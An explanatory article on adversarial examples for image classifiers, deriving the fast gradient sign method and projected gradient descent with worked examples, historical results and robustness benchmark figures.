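# Fast gradient sign and projected gradient descent attacks on image classifiers, and the gap between model scores and human perception

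## What an image classifier computes and what counts as an adversarial example

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. With photographs, the limit is usually so tight that most people notice no change, yet the classifier can switch to a wrong answer with high confidence. The two standard ways of finding such alterations are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small ones. Both use quantities that the classifier's training already computes.

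### From pixels to a confidence

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, is 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes how each picture is stored as 1,024 red values, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue, for 3,072 in all. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. One step on the original scale then becomes 1/255, or about 0.004. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

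The larger size was the input size for AlexNet, which won the 2012 round of a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (An error meant that the right label was not among the model's five highest-scoring ones.) *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet as having eight layers and 60 million weights. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results on. The last layer produces 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each category. The classifier's answer is the category with the largest logit.

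The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. Suppose a classifier with three categories, cat, dog and frog, gives them the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. The classifier's confidence is the probability of its chosen category, here 66.5% for cat, but this does not necessarily mean that it is right 66.5% of the time when it reports that confidence.

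Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong the classifier is. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. If the picture above shows a cat, the loss is −ln(0.665), or 0.41. If it shows a dog, the loss is 1.41, and if it shows a frog, 2.41. The loss is zero when the true label's probability is 100%, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

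### The gradient

Training lowers the loss through many small corrections to the weights, and the gradient gives the direction of each correction. The gradient lists, for each adjustable number, the rate at which the loss changes when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. If the rate for some weight is −3, raising the weight by 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.003. This figure is approximate because the rate changes as the weight changes, which is one reason for keeping the steps small.

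An algorithm called backpropagation computes these rates. It starts from the loss and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to multiply the local rates of change. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the rates for all 60 million of AlexNet's weights.

Backpropagation can also compute the input gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes, with the weights held fixed. This again takes only two passes through the network. Measuring the same rates by changing one value at a time would take another 150,528 runs of the network for a single 224 by 224 color picture.

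### What counts as an adversarial example

An attacker adds a perturbation δ, an array of pixel changes, to an image x with true label y. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) counts the attack as successful if the highest-scoring class for x + δ is not y and δ belongs to a set of allowed perturbations. That set normally contains every perturbation up to a maximum size ε, called the perturbation budget.

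Researchers usually measure a perturbation's size in one of two ways. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary straight-line distance in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The two norms can rank perturbations very differently. Under a max-norm budget of 8/255, an attacker may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 levels. If every value changes by the full 8, the ℓ2 norm is about 1.74. A common ℓ2 budget for the same pictures is 0.5. An attacker could use it to change every value by a little over 2 levels, or to change a single value by half the full scale, about sixteen times the max-norm limit.

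The budget is there to keep the right answer the same. An attacker with no limit could replace the frog with a photograph of a truck, and the classifier would be correct to change its answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that anyone who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same flat grey, which defeats any classifier. They chose their allowed set to stand in for perceptual similarity and said that fuller notions of similarity remained to be worked out. Croce and colleagues likewise treat robustness to small perturbations of this kind as necessary but not sufficient. The budget is a reasonable convention for many purposes, but nobody derived it from measurements of human vision.

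Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so the attacker raises the loss for the true label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, such as "ostrich", and lowers the loss for that label. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) treats an untargeted attack as a targeted attack with every wrong label as a target.

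Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access. Mądry and colleagues describe black-box attackers who know only roughly how the network is built and what data trained it, or who can submit images and see the model's answers but get no gradients. Such an attacker can train a substitute network and attack that instead. The resulting images often fool the real network too, which is called transfer.

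Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. If a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 4,000 of those, clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 50%. If a better attack finds adversarial examples for another 500, robust accuracy falls to 45%, even though the classifier has not changed.

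Strictly speaking, an image is safe only if no allowed perturbation changes the classifier's answer. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact share of safe images is intractable in general, and NP-hard (no known algorithm is efficient in every case) even for single-layer networks. A failed attack does not rule out the perturbations it did not try, so robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true figure. Mathematical certificates give lower bounds, but these are often well below the true figure. Papers still usually report the attack-based figure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust classifiers, found that papers presenting a new robust model still report clean accuracy and robust accuracy side by side.

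### Three datasets and their budgets

Most experiments on this subject use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST, the oldest and easiest, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all centred and scaled to a uniform size (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, divided equally among ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship. ImageNet has over 15 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories, but in research papers the name generally means the portion used in the annual contest AlexNet won, which has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 categories. The contest was first held in 2010 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

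| Dataset | Classes | Values per image | Usual max-norm budget | Largest change, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 784 | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 8 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 150,528 (at 224 × 224) | 4/255 | 4 |

Mądry and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues' RobustBench leaderboard uses limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, as does Bunzel's 2026 comparison.

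Unlike the other figures, the MNIST figure of 76 levels allows a change that is plain to see. A person can still read the digits because they are nearly pure black and white. If ink is 1 and paper is 0, a shift of 0.3 brings them no closer than 0.7 and 0.3. The word "imperceptible", common in this literature, therefore does not describe MNIST attacks at the usual budget.

### The discovery

Attacks on learning systems are older than attacks on deep networks. Spammers were already disguising suspicious words and adding innocent ones to get past filters, and *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes a research field that was established before 2014 and had a dedicated workshop as early as 2007. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) presented a general method for attacking any classifier whose score has a usable gradient. The attacker changes the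 sample by a small step in the direction that lowers the score for "malicious". If the sample is now more than a maximum distance from the starting point, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region, then repeats the process. The same loop, run on the loss of a deep network, is essentially PGD.

Biggio and colleagues first tested their attack on MNIST, against a linear support vector machine (an older type of classifier) that distinguished the digit 3 from the digit 7. They capped the total change at 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels, an average of about 6 per pixel. The classifier reliably labelled the altered 3 as a 7, although the picture only weakly resembled a 7. They also tested the attack on a practical case, malware in PDF files. The classifier counted keywords in the file's structure, and an attacker could add keywords but could not safely remove any. Adding five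 to ten keywords was enough to evade a linear support vector machine almost every time. An attacker who did not know the classifier and trained a substitute on 100 files did only slightly worse.

The small neural networks in the same experiments seemed to hold up much better, but Biggio and colleagues did not take this as strong evidence that they were safe. They attributed the result to the network's score often being nearly flat, which leaves the gradient close to zero and stops the attack after a few steps. When they added a term that drew the sample towards regions with many legitimate files, the attack continued further and evaded the networks far more often.

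Three months later, in December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep networks that classify images, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They were looking for the smallest perturbation, by ℓ2 norm, that would produce a chosen wrong label. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum instead:

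c · ‖δ‖₂ + loss(x + δ, t), with every pixel value of x + δ kept between 0 and 1.

Here t is the target label and c balances keeping the perturbation small against reaching the target. They minimised the objective with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. No single value of c is sure to work. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a procedure in which the attacker reruns the entire optimisation with different values of c until the label changes, and can then narrow c down by repeated halving.

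Szegedy and colleagues used this search to make AlexNet label various ordinary photographs "ostrich". The average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, was 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, or less than 2 levels out of 255. In a comparison on MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the networks still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size.

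The result surprised the people who found it. They had expected a network that does well on new pictures to give the same answer when a picture changes very slightly, since such a change cannot turn one kind of object into another. They wrote that adversarial examples seemed to contradict the networks' ability to generalise. They suggested that such images are extremely improbable, and so almost never turn up in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every image in it, much as there is a rational number close to every real one. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) credits these findings with drawing many computer-vision researchers to the subject.

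Adversarial examples are not limited to deep networks, although many readers thought they were. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same problem, and Szegedy and colleagues had already found adversarial examples for shallow models. The linear support vector machines that failed in Prague are further evidence.

The L-BFGS search was reliable but slow, because each image needed several complete optimisations and each step took at least one forward and one backward pass. Szegedy and colleagues had proposed adding adversarial examples to the training data as a defence. This would mean running the search on the whole training set and repeating it as the weights changed. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes that as almost impossible for large datasets at L-BFGS's speed.

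## The fast gradient sign method: one step

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, all then at Google, introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It replaced the L-BFGS search with a formula that needs only one gradient per image.

### Deriving the step

The attacker wants the perturbation δ that raises the loss for the true label y as much as possible, while changing no pixel value by more than ε. For a deep network that problem is too hard to solve exactly. FGSM solves an easier one, in which a linear approximation stands in for the loss near the image:

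loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g · δ

Here g is the input gradient, and g · δ is the sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … over all the pixel values. The approximation holds each rate of change constant, however much the pixel values change.

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. The max norm limits each pixel value separately, which means that the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. If g₁ is positive, the best choice for δ₁ is +ε, and if g₁ is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term comes to ε times the absolute value of g₁, and no allowed change does better. Doing this for every pixel value gives

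δ = ε · sign(g)

where the sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, written ε‖g‖₁. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, reaches the same answer through Hölder's inequality, by which g · δ can never exceed the largest entry of δ times that same sum.

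A pixel that barely affects the loss therefore moves as far as the most influential one. The max norm measures only the largest change, so once one pixel value has moved by ε, all the others can move by up to ε without increasing the size of the perturbation.

An ℓ2 limit is different because every pixel's change uses up part of a shared budget. The relevant rule is now Cauchy's inequality: g · δ is at most ‖g‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that maximum only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best step is the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

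δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Under an ℓ2 limit, each pixel value moves in proportion to its gradient, and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₂. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give the general rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. If the limit uses the ℓp norm, the predicted rise is ε times the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The max norm pairs with ℓ1, and ℓ2 pairs with itself. Under an ℓ1 limit, which caps the total size of the changes, the attacker would put the entire change into the single most influential pixel value.

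### The algorithm

An untargeted FGSM attack with a max-norm budget takes five steps:

1. Run the image through the classifier and compute the loss for the true label.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels to get the input gradient.
3. Replace every entry of the gradient with its sign.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.
5. Clip any value that has left the valid range, so that on a scale from 0 to 1 a value of 1.02 becomes 1 and a value of −0.01 becomes 0.

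The original formula stops at the fourth step and does not include clipping. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, use a clipping function that enforces both the valid range and the budget. A single sign step cannot exceed the budget, so FGSM needs clipping only to keep pixels in the valid range. The derivation still holds with clipping. If a white pixel has a positive gradient, the best available change is zero because the pixel cannot get any whiter, and clipping produces that result. The ℓ2 step has no such guarantee, because clipping leaves part of the shared budget unused.

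The attack requires only computing the input gradient, plus another forward pass to check whether it worked, since success isn't guaranteed. Kurakin and his co-authors call every output an "adversarial image" whether or not the classifier gets it wrong, so their error rates on "adversarial images" can be well below 100%.

A targeted attack uses the loss for the wanted label t and subtracts the step:

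δ = −ε · sign(input gradient of loss(x, t))

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, chose the target either at random or as the label to which the network gave the lowest probability for the unaltered image. The second choice addresses a weakness of untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 categories are similar and an attack can succeed by changing the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. The least likely label for a dog is usually something very different, such as an airplane. They also tried a version of FGSM that uses the network's predicted label instead of the true one, which suits an attacker who has no labels.

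### A four-pixel example

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier with two classes. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products to get a score s, and gives the positive class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score above zero means "positive". Take a picture with four pixels, x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2), and weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, −3). The true class is positive. The score is

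s = 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.3

which gives the positive class a probability of 57%, so the classifier is right.

The loss is −ln(0.574), or 0.554. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is −(1 − 0.574) · w, or about −0.43 times the weights. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so the factor 0.43 has no effect, and each pixel moves against the sign of its weight. The table compares the FGSM step for ε = 0.1 with an ℓ2 step of the same straight-line length, which is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 because four pixels each change by 0.1.

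| Pixel | Weight | Value | Input gradient | FGSM change | ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.85 | −0.1 | −0.106 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | +0.43 | +0.1 | +0.053 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.21 | −0.1 | −0.026 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.2 | +1.28 | +0.1 | +0.159 |

FGSM turns the picture into (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3). The pixels' contributions to the score fall by 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.3. The total drop is 0.65, which equals ε (0.1) times the sum of the absolute weights (6.5). The score falls from 0.3 to −0.35, the probability of the positive class drops to 41%, and the label flips. Any ε above 0.3/6.5, or about 0.046, would have taken the score below zero.

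The ℓ2 step lowers the score by 0.2 × 3.775 = 0.755, where 3.775 is the ℓ2 norm of the weights. This is the largest fall possible for a step of that ℓ2 length, and FGSM's step of the same length lowers the score by only 0.65. But the ℓ2 step changes the fourth pixel by 0.159, which exceeds the max-norm limit of 0.1. Shrinking the whole step until that pixel changes by exactly 0.1 reduces the fall in the score to 0.475, which is less than FGSM's fall, the largest possible under the max-norm limit.

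### The panda and the first measurements

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* contains the best-known example in this field. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. The attack was untargeted, so it did not aim for "gibbon". Given the sign pattern of the perturbation alone, GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" (a kind of worm) rather than "gibbon", with only 8.2% confidence. The step raised the loss on the panda photograph from 0.55 to at least 4.96, since the 99.3% for "gibbon" left at most 0.7% of the probability for "panda".

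The paper's caption equates the figure of 0.007 with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. That fits a scale about 2 units wide, such as −1 to 1, on which one level is 0.0078. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be nearly two levels. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, likewise puts the change at less than 1/255 of the pixel range, too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store. Saving the altered panda in that format would round each change to a full level or to nothing, so the original demonstration fed the network numbers that an ordinary image file could not have held. Later experiments avoided this problem by using budgets of whole levels.

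The panda is a single image, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports error rates on smaller datasets. The table gives the share of altered test images that each model misclassified and its average confidence in the wrong answers.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
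| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The shallow softmax classifier has no hidden layers. It computes ten weighted sums of the pixels, one per digit, and applies softmax. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. One maxout network misclassified only 0.94% of unaltered MNIST test digits, but after a single gradient step altered the digits, it misclassified almost all of them.

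The MNIST budget is slightly smaller than the 0.3 that later became usual. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, not to pixels on a 0-to-1 scale. The step was therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation and cannot be compared directly with the 8/255 that later papers use.

The maxout network made fewer mistakes than the shallow classifier but was much more confident in the ones it made. Its lower error rate is weak evidence of greater robustness, because FGSM is a less accurate attack on a deep network than on a shallow one.

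### Exact for a linear model, approximate for a deep one

With logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the box. The loss depends on the pixels only through the score, and it rises whenever the score moves towards the wrong class. The score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its rate of change with respect to each pixel is constant, and the sign step moves the score as far towards the wrong class as the budget permits. Because the loss is still curved, the linear approximation gets the size of the rise wrong, predicting 0.277 in the four-pixel example when the actual rise is 0.329, but it still picks out the right perturbation.

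Such a model classifies an image correctly under every allowed perturbation exactly when the image's score is on the correct side of zero by more than ε‖w‖₁ (or somewhat less, if clipping blocks part of the step). FGSM therefore gives the model's exact robust accuracy rather than an upper bound. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested the attack on a logistic regression model that separated the digits 3 and 7. The model misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images and 99% of those altered with ε = 0.25. Before clipping, every 3 gets the same perturbation and every 7 gets its opposite, because within each class the weights alone determine the signs. Even so, the researchers reported that a person would not readily connect the pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

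With three or more classes, a single step can miss a misclassification that another step of the same size would cause, even when every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. The gradient of the loss combines the directions towards all the wrong labels, and the sign of that combination may not be the best step towards any one of them. For such a linear classifier, an attacker can find a misclassification whenever one is within reach by trying a separate sign step from the original image for each wrong label, nine in all on MNIST, that maximises the gap between that label's logit and the true label's. The extra steps could add little against the shallow classifier, because the single step already raises its error rate to 99.9%.

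*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) states that FGSM is guaranteed to be optimal when the input gradient is constant throughout the box of allowed perturbations, but in a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes. For a smooth loss, the largest term that the linear approximation neglects grows with the square of the step's ℓ2 length, so halving ε halves the predicted gain but cuts this error to about a quarter. FGSM is especially prone to this error because it moves every pixel by the full ε, which is the longest step the box permits.

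The error in FGSM's linear approximation matters more in some cases than in others. Networks can be very close to linear along the FGSM direction. When Goodfellow and his co-authors varied ε for one MNIST digit and plotted a maxout network's ten logits, the curves consisted of straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the linear approximation is exact only for infinitely small steps, but they found that the linear term dominated the others in their experiments. However, they measured the average rise in the loss, and an attack can achieve most of the possible rise while failing on many individual images.

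Results on ImageNet show the shortfall clearly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and found that FGSM produced errors on about 63% to 69% of images for budgets from 2 to 32 levels. If the loss had kept rising at its initial rate, a budget sixteen times larger should have raised the error rate by far more than about six percentage points. The companion paper, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, shows the same plateau on all 50,000 validation images. Accuracy fell towards zero only as the budget grew from 32 to 128 levels, by which point the noise had made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well.

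The one-step attack aimed at the least likely label cut Inception v3's accuracy from 78.4% on unaltered images to 27.2% with a budget of 8 levels, but only to 29.5% with a budget of 16. Every perturbation allowed at 8 levels is also allowed at 16, so an attack that always found the best perturbation could not do worse with the larger budget. The single longer step must have missed adversarial examples closer to the original images.

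## Projected gradient descent: many small steps

FGSM's single long step can overshoot in a deep network because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes a short step, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats, moving the image back inside the allowed region whenever a step takes it out.

### From the basic iterative method to PGD

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues called the repeated step the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image, moves each pixel value by one level out of 255 per step, and clips the result after every step. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the budget in levels, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. They chose this rule of thumb to allow enough steps for a pixel value to reach the edge of its range without making the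 experiments too slow. A targeted version stepped towards the label the network had given the lowest probability.

On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the basic iterative method did better than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels but did not improve at larger budgets. In a smaller test, with 102 random images per attack and a budget of 16, Inception v3 still classified 36.3% of the images correctly after FGSM, 28.4% after the basic iterative method and 1.0% after the version aimed at the least likely label. Each attack had its own random images, but chance can hardly explain the difference between 28.4% and 1.0%. The basic iterative method must have missed adversarial examples that existed for most of the 28.4%.

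The name "PGD" first appeared in this literature a year later. In the first version of their paper, from June 2017, Mądry and colleagues wrote the loop as FGSM with an exponent k for the number of steps, noted that it was essentially projected gradient descent, and cited earlier work for it. Biggio and colleagues had used much the same loop in 2013. Mądry and colleagues ran it many times on the same image from random starting points, to test how reliably an attacker could use it to come close to the worst allowed perturbation.

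### The algorithm

An untargeted PGD attack with a max-norm budget goes as follows:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation, drawing every entry from the range −ε to ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the perturbed image, using the loss for the true label.
3. Take a sign step, as in FGSM, but of size α instead of ε.
4. Project the image back: clip every pixel value to within ε of its original value, and to the valid pixel range.
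5. Repeat from 2 for a fixed number of steps, keeping a record of the most damaging image so far.
6. Start again from a new random point, as many times as the computing budget allows, and keep the worst result of all the runs.

Written as a formula, the inner loop is

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where gₜ is the input gradient at the current image xₜ, and Π is the projection, which moves a point to the nearest allowed one. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo show why clipping is the right projection for a box. The problem splits into a separate one for each coordinate, and the nearest allowed value is either the value itself or the end of the range it has passed. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel value that was originally 250 can lie anywhere from 242 to 255. A step to 257 becomes 255, and a step to 240 becomes 242.

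The name confuses many newcomers because the attacker wants to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent is a textbook method for minimizing a function within a set of allowed points, and raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. In a targeted attack, the attacker does descend, lowering the loss for the target label. The textbook method steps along the gradient itself, but Mądry and colleagues used the gradient's sign to make α easier to choose, since every pixel value with a nonzero gradient then moves by exactly α.

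PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM but takes more computation. Running 100 steps from each of 20 starting points requires 2,000 gradients per image, while FGSM requires one. Mądry and colleagues compared the attacks on an MNIST network that they had trained on PGD examples. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from a single start, and 91.8% under 100 steps from a single start. With 20 starts, accuracy fell to 90.4% at 40 steps and 89.3% at 100. Restarts lowered accuracy more than longer runs did here, but they multiplied the computation by 20, compared with 2.5 for the longer runs.

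### A worked example with a curved loss

Suppose that an image has only two pixel values, and that changing them by δ₁ and δ₂ raises the loss by

L = δ₁ − 10δ₁² + 0.3δ₂

The budget is ε = 0.1, and the predicted label changes once the loss has risen by 0.05. The gradient is (1 − 20δ₁, 0.3). At the original image it is (1, 0.3), so FGSM raises both pixel values by the full 0.1. The first pixel contributes 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, because the loss rises until δ₁ reaches 0.05 and then falls back. The second pixel contributes 0.03, which is too little to change the label.

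PGD with a step size of 0.02, started from zero to keep the arithmetic simple, does this:

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.054 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.10 (projected from 0.12) | 0.054 |

After the third step, δ₁ is past the peak at 0.05, so the first entry of the gradient is negative and the fourth step decreases δ₁. Meanwhile, δ₂ keeps increasing until the projection holds it at 0.10. The label flips at the fifth step. The best allowed point is (0.05, 0.10), where the loss has risen by 0.055. PGD comes within 0.001 of that increase.

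A shorter FGSM step would not have worked either. A single sign step of length s moves both pixel values by s and gains 1.3s − 10s², which peaks at about 0.042 when s = 0.065. Reaching the best point requires moving the two pixels by different amounts, which PGD can do because it computes a new gradient after each step.

### Choosing the step size

With a step size of 0.02, δ₁ keeps alternating between 0.04 and 0.06. A step size of 0.01 would land exactly on 0.05 and reach the full rise of 0.055, but it would need ten steps to bring δ₂ to the edge. A step size of 0.04 is worse, because the third step reaches (0.04, 0.10) and flips the label, but the fourth moves to (0.08, 0.10), where the rise is only 0.046 and the classifier is right again.

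An attacker who looks only at the final image would count that run as a failure. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compare 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks and note that many return the last image they reach instead of the best one. Their benchmark avoids this by recording every image that an attack submits to the model.

Mądry and colleagues set the step size α to 2.5ε/100 for a run of 100 steps. For a run of N steps, the same rule gives α = 2.5ε/N. The allowed range for each pixel value is 2ε wide, so a run that starts at one edge may have to travel 2ε to reach the other. The steps total 2.5ε, which is slightly more than that distance. With a budget ε of 8 levels and 20 steps, each step is one level.

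They did not use it everywhere. Their main CIFAR-10 attack took 20 steps of two levels, or 5ε in total. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, a total of 1.33ε, which is less than the 2ε needed to cross the whole allowed range. *WITCHcraft* (Goldstein, Ni and colleagues, 2019) describes iterative sign attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to the step size, and proposes drawing it at random as a remedy that takes less computation than many restarts. A robust accuracy measured with PGD therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts.

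### The ℓ2 version

Under an ℓ2 budget, PGD steps along the gradient itself, rescaled so that every step has length α. If the perturbation exceeds length ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. For example, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. An ℓ2 budget of 0.4 shrinks it to (0.24, 0.32), whereas a max-norm budget of 0.35 changes only the second coordinate, giving (0.3, 0.35).

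The attacker then clips the pixels to their valid range. Since the original pixels were valid, clipping can only move a pixel closer to its original value, so the perturbation stays within the budget. Unlike a single ℓ2 step, PGD can use any budget freed by clipping to change other pixels in later steps.

### Which loss to raise

PGD usually maximizes the same cross-entropy loss used to train the network. The main alternative is the logit margin, which is the largest wrong logit minus the true label's logit and is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. With two classes, both losses give the same sign steps because cross-entropy increases with the margin, but with more classes the steps can differ.

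In the earlier example, the classifier gave cat, dog and frog the logits 2, 1 and 0. If the picture shows a cat, the cross-entropy changes at a rate of −0.335 for the cat logit, +0.245 for dog and +0.090 for frog. (For a wrong label the rate is its probability, and for the true label it is the probability minus one.) Part of each step therefore goes toward raising the frog logit, even though frog is unlikely to become the top label. The margin has rates of −1, +1 and 0, so the whole step goes toward raising dog relative to cat. However, an attack that targets the current runner-up may miss a third label that would have been easier to reach.

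When the classifier gives the true label a probability of almost 100%, the cross-entropy's rates of change with respect to the logits are all close to zero. The sign function ignores the size of a gradient, but computers round extremely small numbers to zero, and a pixel whose gradient is rounded to zero does not change. The margin's rates stay at −1 and +1 at any level of confidence. Cinà and colleagues list cross-entropy and the margin among the three losses that most attacks now use. The third is a ratio of two differences between logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect it.

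Mądry and colleagues found that attacks using the cross-entropy and margin losses were about equally strong against their PGD-trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 45.8% of the images after 20 steps with cross-entropy and 46.8% after 30 steps with the margin loss. On MNIST, with 40 steps each, the figures were 93.2% and 94.0%. Cross-entropy was slightly stronger both times, though such small differences may not carry over to other networks.

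### How close PGD comes to the worst case

Many-step attacks are much stronger than one-step attacks on ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers in the standard way, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's, and attacked both with a budget of 8 levels.

| Network | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |

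Testing the wide network with FGSM alone would suggest that about a third of its answers were safe from attack. Its accuracy under PGD is only 3.5%, so at least 29% of its answers seemed safe under FGSM but were not. The 3.5% is an upper bound on the share that are safe, because a stronger attack could lower it further.

Mądry and colleagues did not know the exact maximum loss, so they looked for signs that PGD was getting stuck. The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, points from which no small move raises it, and a run that ends at a low one would miss the higher ones. If this happened often, runs from different starting points should end with very different losses.

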